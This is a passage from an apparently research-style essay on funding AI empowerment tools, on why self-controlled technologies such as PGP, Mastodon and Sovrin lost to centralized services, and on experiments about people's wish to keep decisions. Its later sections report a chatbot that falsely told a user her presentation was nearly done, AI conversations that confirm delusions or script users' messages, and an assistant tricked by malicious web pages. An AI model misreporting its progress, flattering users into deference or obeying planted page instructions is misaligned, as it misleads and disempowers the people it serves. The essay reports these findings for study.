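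The newest attempt to change the market is the Pro-Human AI Coalition. Project Liberty announced its launch on 15 September in *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). The coalition's steering committee includes the Future of Life Institute, the Omidyar group and the research institute Mila. Members plan to coordinate policy, design safe and open AI systems, work with countries other than the US and China, develop campaign messages, and create demand and incentives for better AI. Creating demand bears most directly on the public-goods problem, because 50 organisations that agreed to buy the same tool could share its cost. The coalition doesn't appear to have published a budget or a purchasing plan.

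### Whether weak results explain the shortage

The public-goods argument explains why companies don't fund these tools, but it doesn't explain why charitable foundations don't, since they exist to pay for things that mostly benefit other people. If foundations also decline, they may doubt that the tools work.

*Forecasting is way overrated* makes this case about forecasting. It estimates that effective altruists, who try to give where it does the most good, have spent nearly $100 million on the field. It cites hens freed from cages and lives saved by malaria nets as results of other giving, but finds no forecast that led to a demonstrably better decision about anything important. The essay accepts that donors should sometimes fund projects with a small chance of enormous benefit, but argues that they should stop when the benefit doesn't appear. It suggests that donors may have kept funding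 forecasting because it is fun and had become part of the community's culture.

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, who has an obvious interest in the answer, replies that much of the evidence is confidential. The institute says it has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models and has advised senior American national security officials. Its best public example is a tournament in which forecasters predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing tests. Coefficient then invited proposals for better tests, citing the tournament, and told the institute that the tournament had played a part in the decision.

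That is real evidence of influence, but on a foundation that had already commissioned forecasts from the institute, so it is a poor guide to whether a sceptical ministry would change its mind. Influence can also do harm. One commenter feared that the institute's advice had made companies' policies worse, and considered it absurd that the tournament's best forecasters gave only a 1% chance that AI would cause human extinction. The chief executive accepts that forecasters have often underestimated AI progress and that the field has had far less impact than he or she once hoped.

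Even a tiny effect could justify the cost if the decisions are large enough. If forecasts informed 1% of a $100 billion budget and made that part 1% more effective, they would be worth $10 million a year. If they made it only 0.1% more effective, they would be worth $1 million, and nobody could tell the difference by looking at the budget. The essay warns against sums like this because people are bad at estimating small percentages. Funders therefore have a good reason to pay for experiments, in which some officials get forecasts and others don't, before they pay for another platform.

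The two explanations are also connected, because a company learns from its sales whether customers value a product, but a free fact-checker gets no such signal. One commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program*, which announced the forecasting programme, wanted forecasting organisations to try to earn money for this reason. But judging by revenue would rank betting on basketball far above a forecast of how AI might erode democracy, because revenue is a useful test of a tool that helps its buyer and a poor test of one that mostly benefits everyone else.

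Coefficient hasn't publicly explained why it closed the fund, so the closure is weak evidence for either explanation. Weak results seem to me a plausible reason for donors to spend less on forecasting, given how much they have already spent on it. But they are a poor reason to neglect fact-checking, mediation and oversight tools, which have had far less money and far fewer trials.

There may soon be more money for these tools than teams with tested products and willing users can spend. EA Funds is betting that a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive, and is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund that will also support forecasting. *Closing the LTFF* describes funders trying to work out how to spend billions of dollars from AI companies' employees. QURI's founder hadn't yet seen this money reach reasoning tools.

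### Four ways to pay

Grants suit the earliest work, when nobody knows which tool will succeed. The fellowship produced more than 25 projects for perhaps $2 million because its fellows didn't have to find customers first. But a grant pays for effort whether or not anyone uses the result, and a small charity can lose its income when one foundation changes its plans. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to reduce this dependence by matching other people's donations, for example by giving two dollars for every dollar they give. Matching doesn't remove the temptation to let others pay. In the fact-checking example, a $1 gift matched in this way would produce $12 of benefit, but the donor's own share would be less than a ten-thousandth of a cent, so matching works only on people who already care about the benefit to others.

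A prize pays only for success, which should appeal to donors who doubt the results. Forecasting suits prizes because judges can score predictions against what happened. But a prize for accuracy could go to a forecaster whom no official consults, and mediation is much harder to score. Prizes also favour teams that can afford to lose. A team that spends $300,000 for a one-in-five chance of winning needs a prize of more than $1.5 million to justify the attempt, and it needs the $300,000 first. Retroactive funding, which rewards useful work once it is done without defining it in advance, has the same drawback. In the discussion of QURI's closure, one commenter thought that a large retroactive scheme might need at least $10 million to start.

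With an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises to buy a product at a set price if somebody makes one that meets a standard. In 2009, governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in this way to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. A foundation could similarly promise a fact-checking company 50 cents a year for each of the first 20 million people who use its service. The company would need enough users to cover its $10 million cost, so it would have to think about adoption from the start. With only 4 million users, it would receive $2 million and lose $8 million, and few start-ups could take that risk without a higher price.

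Setting the standard is difficult. Doctors can measure whether a vaccine prevents disease, but people disagree about what counts as a fair fact-check. One reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that half the public would consider such tools left-wing and the other half right-wing, even if they were perfectly unbiased. A funder could require people on opposing political sides to rate the service as fair, but a company might then avoid the controversial claims that most need checking. Commitments are more promising for tools with a measurable result, such as software that answers residents' questions about a planning proposal as accurately as an expert.

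Public procurement comes closest to solving Samuelson's problem, because a government can collect 50 cents from everyone through taxes. A government also has far more to spend. The British housing ministry's £8.2 million contract for one planning prototype is roughly what Coefficient meant to spend on its entire round. But the ministry also hopes for near-instant decisions, so the same money can go to software that displaces planning officers. A contract could guard against this by tying payment to results, such as how many errors officers catch, and by requiring that officers can still decide cases without the software. Cities may soon have more money to try this, since the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation are offering $50 million to help them improve public services with AI.

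Falling costs may make some of this unnecessary. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive expects that AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. If the cost of the fact-checking service fell from $10 million to $100,000, a newspaper that gained $150,000 from it would pay the full cost, and everyone else could use it free. A lower price wouldn't help with oversight tools, because an institution that fears exposure would refuse them even if they were free. The best buyer for those tools is probably a national audit office, because it already has a legal right to see the records and the software would make its own work easier.

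## Why private and self-controlled technologies lost to centralized services

Since the early 1990s, programmers have built many self-sovereign technologies, which let users hold their own data, keys or identity instead of leaving them with a company, but most people have stayed with centralized services. This history matters for empowerment tools because they also ask people to do a little more work in return for more control. Email is a partial success, since it runs on open standards that nobody owns and nearly everyone uses it. But a few large companies now handle much of the world's email and can read almost all of what they handle.

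### Encrypted email

PGP, a program first released in 1991, scrambles an email so that only the intended reader can unscramble it. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to them, and a private key, which unscrambles it. To send a friend a scrambled email, a user needs the friend's public key, and the friend must have set up the software too.

*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) tested whether ordinary people could encrypt email with PGP 5.0, which had an attractive interface with labelled buttons. The 12 participants were experienced email users, but none could explain how public keys work. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted copy of a secret itinerary to five colleagues. They had to create a pair of keys, publish the public one, find the colleagues' keys and use the right ones.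 They had the manuals, and an experimenter posing as the colleagues emailed them when something went wrong.

Four of the 12 participants succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of those apparently believed the software had encrypted it. Seven at first encrypted the message with their own key, so their colleagues couldn't open it. Another participant created a pair of keys for each colleague, but the colleagues didn't have those keys. With so few people, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%, but even 65% would be terrible for software whose users can't take back a leaked secret.

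Whitten and Tygar blamed the interface, and argued that security software needs different design principles from other software, partly because security is usually a secondary goal. People want to send an email, so they put off learning about keys or assume their security is working. According to Sheng and colleagues, the computer scientist Simson Garfinkel attributed the same results to the way PGP had people certify keys. If he was right, a better interface would achieve little as long as users had to manage keys at all.

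Later evidence favours Garfinkel. In 2015 researchers asked ten pairs of people to write to each other with Mailvelope, a newer program based on PGP, and nine pairs failed. Only one of those nine exchanged public keys, BuzzFeed News reported, and one participant said that in real life "I would have just given up and called." People did well with a research tool called Private WebMail, which managed the keys for them. They did equally well whether it encrypted messages automatically or required a click, which suggests that people struggle with managing keys rather than with the extra step of encrypting a message.

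Few people encrypt their email, even where they have had decades to learn how. Stransky and colleagues examined 81 million emails from 27 years at a German university and found that about 5% of users had ever used either of the two main encryption systems. Only 0.06% of the emails were encrypted.

### Mastodon, Solid and Sovrin

Mastodon is a federated social network. Its users join one of many independently run servers, each with its own rules, and can follow people on the others. It had an unusually good opportunity to grow just after Elon Musk bought Twitter, its main rival, when many people were angry at Twitter. According to Marketful's *43 Mastodon Statistics for 2026* (2026), a marketing site's compilation, Mastodon reached 2.6 million monthly users in November 2022. By April 2026 that number had fallen by over 60%, to between 750,000 and 1 million, although more than 10.5 million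 accounts exist. Meta's Threads, which people could join with an Instagram account they already had, passed 400 million monthly users in 2025.

A personal data store keeps someone's information in one place that they control, and apps ask permission to use it. The best-known version is Solid, started by Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web. A Solid user could keep their photographs in a "pod" and switch from one photo app to another without moving them. But people have little reason to get a pod until good apps use it, and developers have little reason to write those apps until many people have pods. The government of Flanders, in Belgium, planned to offer pods to its more than six million residents, which could have given developers enough users to write for. No count of active Solid users appears to be public, so the plan's success is hard to judge, but no widely used consumer app depends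 on Solid.

Self-sovereign identity applies the same idea to documents. A graduate could keep a digital diploma on a phone, and an employer could check the university's signature against a shared ledger without contacting the university or a company in the middle. Sovrin launched such a ledger in 2017. When the Sovrin Foundation (2025) announced its likely closure, it said that use had declined and that no new organisation had joined in 2024 to write records to the ledger. It also mentioned unclear regulation, technical problems, a $2 million debt from its previous board and too little help from the organisations that ran the ledger's computers. Utah dissolved the foundation in May 2025, and the ledger survives as a read-only archive, according to the Sovrin Foundation (2026).

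Sovrin's ideas did better than its network. ID Tech Wire's *'The Community Moved On'* (2024) credits Sovrin with helping to popularise types of identifiers and digital credentials that are now accepted standards. A technology can therefore fail as an independent network and still influence what governments and large companies build.

### Marlinspike's argument about servers

Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, gave the best-known explanation for this pattern in *My first impressions of web3* (2022). Web3 is a movement to rebuild online services on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain without a central owner. Marlinspike argues that people, and even organisations that write software all day, don't want to run their own servers and never will. The early web was designed on the assumption that everyone would have their own server, but the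 companies that offered to run servers for people won.

He adds that a protocol, a standard that many independent programs follow, changes much more slowly than a platform with one owner. Email was still unencrypted after more than 30 years, while WhatsApp encrypted all its messages within a year. The PGP test included a small example of this problem. PGP 5.0 had introduced a new type of key, and people with older versions couldn't read messages encrypted with it. The experimenters gave one of the imaginary colleagues an old key, and he told three participants who had done everything else correctly that he couldn't open the message.

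Marlinspike tried web3 by building two apps and an NFT, a blockchain record of who owns something such as a picture. A phone can't hold the whole blockchain, so almost every app got its blockchain data from one of two companies and didn't check it. His NFT's picture was on an ordinary server that he controlled, so he could show one image to people browsing a marketplace and a pile-of-dung emoji to whoever bought it. After a few days OpenSea, a large marketplace, removed the NFT. It then vanished from his digital wallet too, because the wallet relied on OpenSea's data to show what he owned. The blockchain still recorded him as the owner, but that made no practical difference.

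Some critics thought Marlinspike had exaggerated. Staltz, in *Some people want to run their own servers*, agrees that web3 is quietly centralizing but disputes the claim that people don't want to run their own servers. *Unpacking Moxie's "People don't want to run their own servers, and never will"* accepts that running a home server is very hard for people without technical skills, but points out that in some ways people are already doing it. *Answering Moxie's web3 piece* mostly sides with Marlinspike, but notes that Buterin disagrees with him. Buterin, whose Ethereum was the main blockchain in question, expected phones to start running software light enough to check the blockchain's data for themselves. Phones would then no longer have to accept servers' answers unverified, but somebody would still have to run the servers.

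Mastodon's more than 10,000 servers show that some people do want to run their own. This hardly weakens Marlinspike's argument, because the other 99% of Mastodon's users rely on somebody else's server, as they would with a company, though they can choose whose. A commenter in *Web3*, a discussion on the Spritely Institute's forum, argues more usefully that people will gladly run servers but don't want to administer or update them. If something else did the maintenance, running a server might become as ordinary as owning a router.

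### Why central services kept their lead

Marlinspike's argument covers effort and slow upgrades. Network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it, were at least as damaging. Two people can exchange encrypted email only if both have set it up. If a share *s* of people have done so, and anyone might write to anyone, encryption works for only *s*² of the pairs. At 5%, roughly the share at the German university, that is 0.25% of pairs, and even at 50% it is only a quarter. Early users of PGP therefore did all the work and got almost none of the benefit. (Groups of friends who adopt it together do much better than the formula, which is why encrypted email survives among journalists and activists.)

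When people hold their own keys, nobody else can replace a lost one. One of Whitten and Tygar's 12 participants forgot her pass phrase during the 90-minute test and had to start again with new keys. A bank customer who forgets a password can call the bank. If 2% of people lost their keys each year (an invented rate), 18% would lose them at least once in ten years, along with whatever the keys protected. Many people would sensibly prefer a company that can read their files to a system that might lock them out permanently.

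Spam and abuse take much more work to fight when each server operator does it alone. A large email provider sees billions of messages and can recognise a new fraud quickly, while the operator of a small mail server has to convince the big providers that its messages aren't junk. Mastodon's servers average fewer than 100 active users each, though their sizes vary enormously. Each needs someone, usually unpaid, to deal with harassment and illegal images. A centralized service can spread that work over hundreds of millions of users.

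Finally, online services need money to run. Advertising lets Google and Meta offer theirs free in return for data, which most users don't think of as payment. Mastodon had revenue of €2.2 million in 2024, and fewer than 1% of its users donated regularly. Small recurring donations brought in €249,000, about 11% of the total, so even this network depended mainly on larger sources of money. Sovrin had a similar weakness. *Sovrin Announces MainNet's 'Likely Shutdown'* quotes Riley Hughes, who used to work there, as observing that without an incentive to keep the ledger's computers running "eventually the network would break down".

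These disadvantages could be small and still keep most people from switching to a self-sovereign service, because the centralized one was usually free, worked immediately and already had their friends on it.

### Privacy that reached billions of people

Web encryption spread because visitors didn't have to do anything. It stops others on the network from reading what passes between a browser and a site, but the site needs a certificate to prove its identity. Site owners used to have to buy one, install it by hand and remember to renew it. In late 2015 a nonprofit, Let's Encrypt, began issuing free certificates that software could fetch and renew automatically. Over about five years, the share of pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections rose from around 40% to around 80%. Google's Chrome browser also helped by starting to label unencrypted sites "not secure", as did many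 hosting companies by switching encryption on for all their customers.

WhatsApp did the same for messages. By April 2016 it had turned on end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipient can undo, for more than a billion people. The app created and exchanged the keys itself, so people who had never heard of a public key were using one. Because everyone got the update, *s* went from almost nothing to almost 100%. Marlinspike's contrast between WhatsApp and email is fair, although he is partly praising his own work, because WhatsApp used the encryption method that he and his colleagues had developed for Signal.

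Both successes required no effort from ordinary users, reached them through a distributor they already used, and took away nothing they cared about. PGP met none of these conditions. Marlinspike similarly argues that designers should accept central servers and use cryptography so that people don't have to trust whoever runs them.

But WhatsApp's users got privacy without getting much control. Meta still owns the app, can see who talks to whom and when, and decides what features it has. Someone who dislikes those decisions can leave only by persuading their friends to leave too. Web encryption protects what people send to Facebook without giving them any say in what Facebook does with it. So while these cases are good evidence that a protective technology can reach billions of people, they are weak evidence that a technology that redistributes power can do the same.

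### The EU's digital identity wallet

A better test of user control is under way in Europe. EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. This phone app holds documents such as an identity card, a driving licence and education records, and lets the user share only the information a service needs. The state issues the main documents and can withdraw them, so the wallet is less independent than Sovrin was meant to be, but the state also has a reason to get it to everyone. Using the wallet is voluntary, but the law deals directly with the network effect by requiring services to accept it even if few people have it. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* gives the end of 2026 as the date for public services and the end of 2027 for some private ones, which may include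 banks and telecoms companies.

Most countries will miss the deadline. The EU's cybersecurity agency, quoted in Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*, said that nobody had deployed or certified a wallet as of early 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 member states had delivered one by September. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a tracker that also covers ten countries outside the EU, still counted three wallets in production in late October, eight in public trials, and 22 in closed trials. Even the three in production were awaiting formal notification to the EU, and Denmark's lacked some of the required functions.

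On 2 December a Latvian official said that practically no country would have its EU digital identity wallet ready on time (Daily Baltic, *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027*, 2026). The European Commission was still working out how to certify the wallets. Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January with around 40 partners (Liang, *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet 'd-you'*, 2026). Estonia, which is famous for its digital government, only invited bids in May 2026 and expected to need about a year to sign a contract.

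People use some of the national apps that are due to become EU wallets. Italians activated digital documents in the government's IO app 12 million times in a year and a half, according to Istituto Poligrafico e Zecca dello Stato's *The IT-Wallet System Opens Testing to Private Companies* (2026). That is about one activation for every five residents, although many users may rarely open the app again. France's app had handled 6.5 million logins to public and private services, and people had used it to produce 655,000 proofs of identity, according to Biometric Update's *France's national digital ID scaling up after graduating from pilot*. These figures far exceed anything Sovrin achieved, which suggests that a state can distribute such a tool. It is not yet clear whether people will use the wallet to limit what they disclose, or just because it is quicker than finding their identity card.

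### What AI could change

AI could remove much of the effort that kept people from using PGP. An assistant could create the keys, find the right one for each recipient and warn users before they sent a secret unencrypted. It could also install updates on a home server and notice when a backup had failed, the kind of administration that the Spritely commenter thought people wanted to avoid. And it could make keys recoverable using a method cryptographers have long known, which splits a key among five friends so that any three can restore it. If each friend had a 10% chance of losing their part, the owner would lose the key less than 1% of the time, compared with 10% for a single copy with the same risk. Few people bother to arrange this today, but they might if an assistant could do it in a minute.

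Making software easier to build, Marlinspike's other recommendation in 2022, could matter even more. He argued that as long as software takes a large team working full time, it will tend to serve that team's interests, and he thought it was getting harder to build. With today's coding agents, a few volunteers could maintain an app that once needed a company, though they would still have to attract users and pay for computing.

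AI could make spam and moderation easier or harder for small servers to handle. It can read abuse reports for the volunteer who runs a server, but it also lets spammers write plausible messages in bulk. Large providers see more of those messages and can probably adapt sooner.

An assistant that holds someone's keys also has a great deal of power over them. If a company runs the assistant, the user has only replaced one centralized service with another. The assistant could also be tricked by the malicious web pages that Buterin worries about, and a leaked key can't be undone the way a stolen payment can be refunded. Running the model on the user's own device would reduce the dependence on a company but make the assistant somewhat less capable, and malicious pages could still trick it.

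Other obstacles carry over to AI tools almost unchanged. Mediators need the other side to take part, as encrypted email does. Slow upgrades may hurt volunteer projects more than before, because AI models improve so quickly. Companies can also offer assistants free or below cost and profit from what they learn about users. This learning gives users a new reason to stay, because an assistant that has learned someone's work and habits over three years is hard to replace.

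The lesson from WhatsApp and Let's Encrypt is also harder to apply to agency than to privacy. Encryption works even if users never think about it, but people can't make a decision without thinking about it. Some empowerment tools can still work by default, such as a correction under a misleading post. Others, such as a mediator that interviews residents or a tutor that withholds the answer, work only if people make an effort. Control is a secondary goal for the users of these tools, as security was for the users Whitten and Tygar studied, so someone who wants a report finished by five o'clock will tend to choose the AI that finishes it.

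Developers can at least avoid adding to that effort by letting AI do the setup and involving the user only when there is something to decide. Governments could make it easier to switch assistants by requiring AI companies to let people take their assistant's memory to a rival, in a form the rival can use. This would do for assistants roughly what the duty to accept the wallet is meant to do for digital identity. If the wallet is any guide, agreeing on the format could take years.

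## How much people will give up to keep decisions in their own hands

Many people who never learned to use PGP may still have wanted control over their messages, but not enough to make the effort. Economists have tried to measure the control premium, which is the expected gain a person gives up to decide for themselves. If it is large, people might keep making many decisions themselves after AI could make better ones, even where no law requires them to.

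How much people will give up to keep making a decision themselves depends largely on what they value about making it. An investor who manages their own savings only because they expect to earn more that way will delegate once AI earns more. One who values the act of choosing may accept lower returns for it, and will hold out for longer. One who wants the power to take the decision back, in case an adviser does badly or starts serving somebody else, may delegate at once if they can cancel at any time.

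### Paying to rely on oneself

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) reports the best-known measurement. Each participant chose between two bets worth $20. One paid out if the participant later answered a particular quiz question correctly, and the other if a partner answered a different question correctly. Before hearing about the bets, participants looked at each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they or their partner would get it right. The experimenters could therefore tell whether participants bet on themselves because they thought they were more likely to win or despite thinking their partner was.

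People bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. Based on their own estimates, they would have done so 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money. On average, they would give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to have the money depend on their own answer.

That average describes few of the participants. The working paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), reports the same premium with somewhat different shares of bets, and also gives individual results. By its stricter method, 45 of the 69 people whose choices followed a consistent rule had no premium, and six would pay to avoid relying on themselves. The other 18 would give up an average of $3.02, or about 38% of what a typical bet was worth. Most of the people with no premium still preferred their own question when the chances were equal.

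Overconfidence explained about two-thirds of people's excess bets on themselves in the working paper's main groups, and the control premium explained the rest. The difference matters for AI because overconfidence is a mistaken belief about the outcome, which people may correct once they have seen AI do better for a year or two.

Familiarity might reduce the premium too, but the evidence is mixed. Owens and colleagues told 26 participants how well their partner had done on an earlier quiz and how hard other people had found the question. The average premium per person didn't fall, but the group bet on themselves hardly more often than their estimates justified, because a few members repeatedly preferred their partner's question. If a known track record does weaken the wish for control, AI has an advantage over a stranger, since a buyer can test it first.

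Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used another method to isolate the act of choosing. They found the point at which each participant was just willing to hand over a decision. Later, they asked the same participant to value the gambles that would have resulted from keeping the decision and from handing it over, with no decision to make. Anyone who valued the gamble from handing over more highly must have been giving something up in order to decide. A large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond any benefit it brought them.

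Both experiments are good evidence that many people value choosing for its own sake. But they involved small sums, and the alternative was relying on another person, not AI. In the quiz experiment, participants had to answer their own questions whichever bets they chose, so keeping control cost them money but took no extra effort. In ordinary life, people who keep a decision usually have to do the work of making it.

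### What a fixed premium is worth as AI improves

Suppose someone will give up 10% of what AI could earn them to decide for themselves. If the AI would earn $100, they keep deciding as long as they can earn at least $90. They delegate once the AI would earn more than 100 ÷ 90 times what they would, an advantage of about 11%. If *k* is the premium, the fraction of the AI's earnings they will give up, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 − *k*).

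The table below assumes that the AI starts out as good as the person and then improves relative to them at a steady rate (both rates are invented). The 38% row describes the 18 people who most wanted control.

**Illustration: how long a control premium delays delegation**

| Share of earnings the person will give up | AI advantage at which they delegate | Delay if AI gains 10% a year | Delay if AI gains 30% a year |
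|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9% | 10 months | 4 months |
| 10% | 11% | 13 months | 5 months |
| 15% | 18% | 20 months | 7 months |
| 38% | 61% | 5 years | 22 months |

A fixed premium therefore delays delegation but doesn't prevent it, and the faster AI improves, the shorter the delay. People differ so much that they wouldn't all switch at once. If the quiz players were typical, about two-thirds of people would delegate almost as soon as AI was better. A determined minority would hold out for years, but by then most of the market for software that leaves decisions to people might be gone.

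The calculation could be wrong if the premium isn't a fixed share of the stakes. Someone might give up 10% of a $20 bet for the fun of deciding, but not 10% of their pension. People may refuse to hand over some decisions however much they would gain. Few would let AI choose their spouse, however good its record with other couples, because part of what they want is to make the choice themselves. People might also value choosing more when they have fewer choices left. Neither experiment tested these possibilities.

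At work, the employer usually pays for letting employees make the decisions they enjoy making. In the earlier example of a $100,000 job, a replacement system that worked gained the employer $32,000 a year more than a tool that assisted the worker. A worker who took a 10% pay cut to keep making the decisions would make up less than a third of that difference. So even strong preferences among employees may do little to slow delegation to AI unless employees can bargain together or a rule protects their role.

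### How little control people settle for

People may accept AI much sooner if it leaves them some say. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well real American high school students had done on a maths test. They could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus. If they chose the model, some participants had to use its forecasts unchanged, while others could make limited changes.

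**Share of participants who chose the model**

| Changes they could make | First study (288 people) | Second study (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | Not tested |
| Move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Move each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Move each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |

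Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to two percentiles persuaded nearly as many of them to use it as letting them adjust by ten, even though two is tiny next to the model's typical error of 17.5. Those limited to two changed the forecasts by only 1.3 on average. They also forecast better than the people who couldn't make changes, because more of them used the model. In a third study, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the model forecast better than they did.

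*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that people want to be an author of the outcome, which would explain both these results and the quiz bets. A small contribution may be enough for that. If so, the experiments measure the value of taking part in a choice more than the value of determining it.

This is useful to people who build empowerment tools, since users may welcome advice they can edit. It is at least as useful to someone selling a system that makes the decisions. A planning officer who can change a few sentences of an AI's report may feel that the decision is theirs, even if they would never have reached it alone. A supplier could satisfy the officer's wish for control while giving them little influence over who gets permission to build a garage.

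The model in these studies was a formula that produced one number per student. Many people now accept far more from AI, such as a whole blog post from one request to Claude Code. They can still rewrite the post afterwards, but they don't ask for changes during the session.

Small rewards and small obstacles can also outweigh people's stated preferences. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (2026, first circulated in 2017), Athey, Catalini and colleagues studied thousands of MIT students signing up for bitcoin wallets. The researchers asked for friends' email addresses and offered some students a free pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. The order of the wallets on the screen also affected which one students picked, often against their stated privacy preferences. Giving students more information about the privacy trade-offs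 didn't close the gap between what they said they wanted and what they chose.

Privacy differs from control over decisions, and handing over a friend's address harms the friend more than the student. The experiment is still a reason for caution about surveys in which people say they want to stay in charge of AI. It also suggests why people who valued privacy bought few products that offered it. When a default setting lets AI act alone, someone who does want to decide, but not strongly, may never get around to changing it.

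### Following AI when it is wrong

In the quiz experiment, people gave up money to rely on their own answers, but experiments with chatbots seem to show the opposite. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the most famous such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

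In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80%.

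People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those who worked alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. It was more common among people who trusted AI and less common among those who did well on an intelligence test. In another of the experiments, people were paid for each correct answer and told whether they had been right, but the chatbot's mistakes still lowered their scores.

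The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds, because its wrong answers were the ones that occur to most people anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If the whole fall came from puzzles where people consulted the chatbot, consulting it lowered their success rate on those puzzles by about 27 percentage points, which is still a large effect.

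Following the chatbot was also a reasonable bet for someone who wanted the right answer. Averaged over its good and bad advice, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, more than the people who worked alone. If they had gone on trusting it to the same extent, it would have had to be wrong on about 64% of the puzzles before it lowered their scores overall. Most chatbots people had used before were much more reliable than that. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible, though people who defer without noticing are badly placed to tell when it stops being better. (If millions of them consult the same AI, they may also all make the same mistake at once.)

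Two differences could explain the seemingly conflicting results of the two quiz experiments. Following the chatbot saved people the effort of solving a puzzle, while betting on a partner saved no work. People with the chatbot also typed in the answer themselves and could overrule the chatbot at any time, so they could feel that the answer was theirs. This fits the finding about adjustable forecasts. A wish to choose may protect people from having a decision taken away, but it protects them much less when they keep the final say and stop using it.

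### What daily users feel they gain

People who use AI every day often feel that it gives them more control. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants recorded videos about their chatbot use and gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. Twelve gave a further interview. Most participants mainly used ChatGPT.

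Most commonly, participants felt more able to shape their own lives. They said chatbots helped them finish tasks, organise their thoughts, understand their feelings and deal with other people. This feeling usually mattered more to them than the AI's mistakes. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%, and had helped her leave a religious cult.

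The gains seldom extended to institutions. A father in Singapore learned enough about autism from AI to judge whether his son's clinicians were any good, which gave him some power over a system that had been hard to deal with. But participants generally didn't feel more able to influence the labour market, government or AI itself. An actor in Berlin said of AI's effect on society, "I can't stop it." Individual use of AI may therefore satisfy people's wish for control without giving them a reason to ask who controls the institutions around them.

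The people with the least predictable lives reported the largest gains from AI. One American with several jobs and few people to turn to described her chatbot as a trainer, a nutritionist and a big sister, while a teacher in Singapore with plenty of friends used his for paperwork. People who doubted their own judgement were more likely to defer to the AI and to blame themselves when it failed. So the users who feel most empowered may include those who would struggle most without it.

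These are reports of how people felt, and Beacock and colleagues say some of the gains may be illusory or may leave people less skilled later. The team recruited people who already used chatbots heavily, so the results leave out anyone who had given up on them. Google, which sells a chatbot, paid for the research. Still, the interviews suggest the control premium could speed up AI adoption. If AI makes people feel in control, and they will give something up for that feeling, they have one more reason to use it.

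Records of actual conversations are less encouraging about a small minority of users. *Who's in Charge?* uses privacy-preserving software to analyse 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. It counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation may lead to this if, for example, the AI confirms a delusion, tells the user that their partner is toxic, or writes every message the user sends to someone they are dating.

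Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, though more often when people discussed relationships or their way of life. Even at a rate of one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 such conversations daily. The software rated the potential for harm because the conversations usually didn't show what people did next. In some, users came back and said what had happened. A few regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, and one recurring complaint was "it wasn't me".

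Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. They also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. A company that trained its models to maximise approval could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to. Users might have rated these conversations highly because people have a lasting wish to defer, or only because they enjoy being told they are right. Some users' later regrets suggest that writing their own words mattered more to them than they realised when they asked for a script.

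### The power to take a decision back

None of these studies measures what people would pay for the power to take a decision back. The quiz bets and the gambles measure how much people value choosing, separately from the expected outcome. The adjustable forecasts mix the two, because people may have thought their changes would improve the results. Participants in the chatbot experiments could ignore the AI at any time, but nobody asked what they would pay to keep that freedom. *Who's in Charge?* deliberately leaves out whether people still have the capacity to act differently. The closest test is the third study by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people made ten forecasts by one method and could then pick another for the next ten at no charge.

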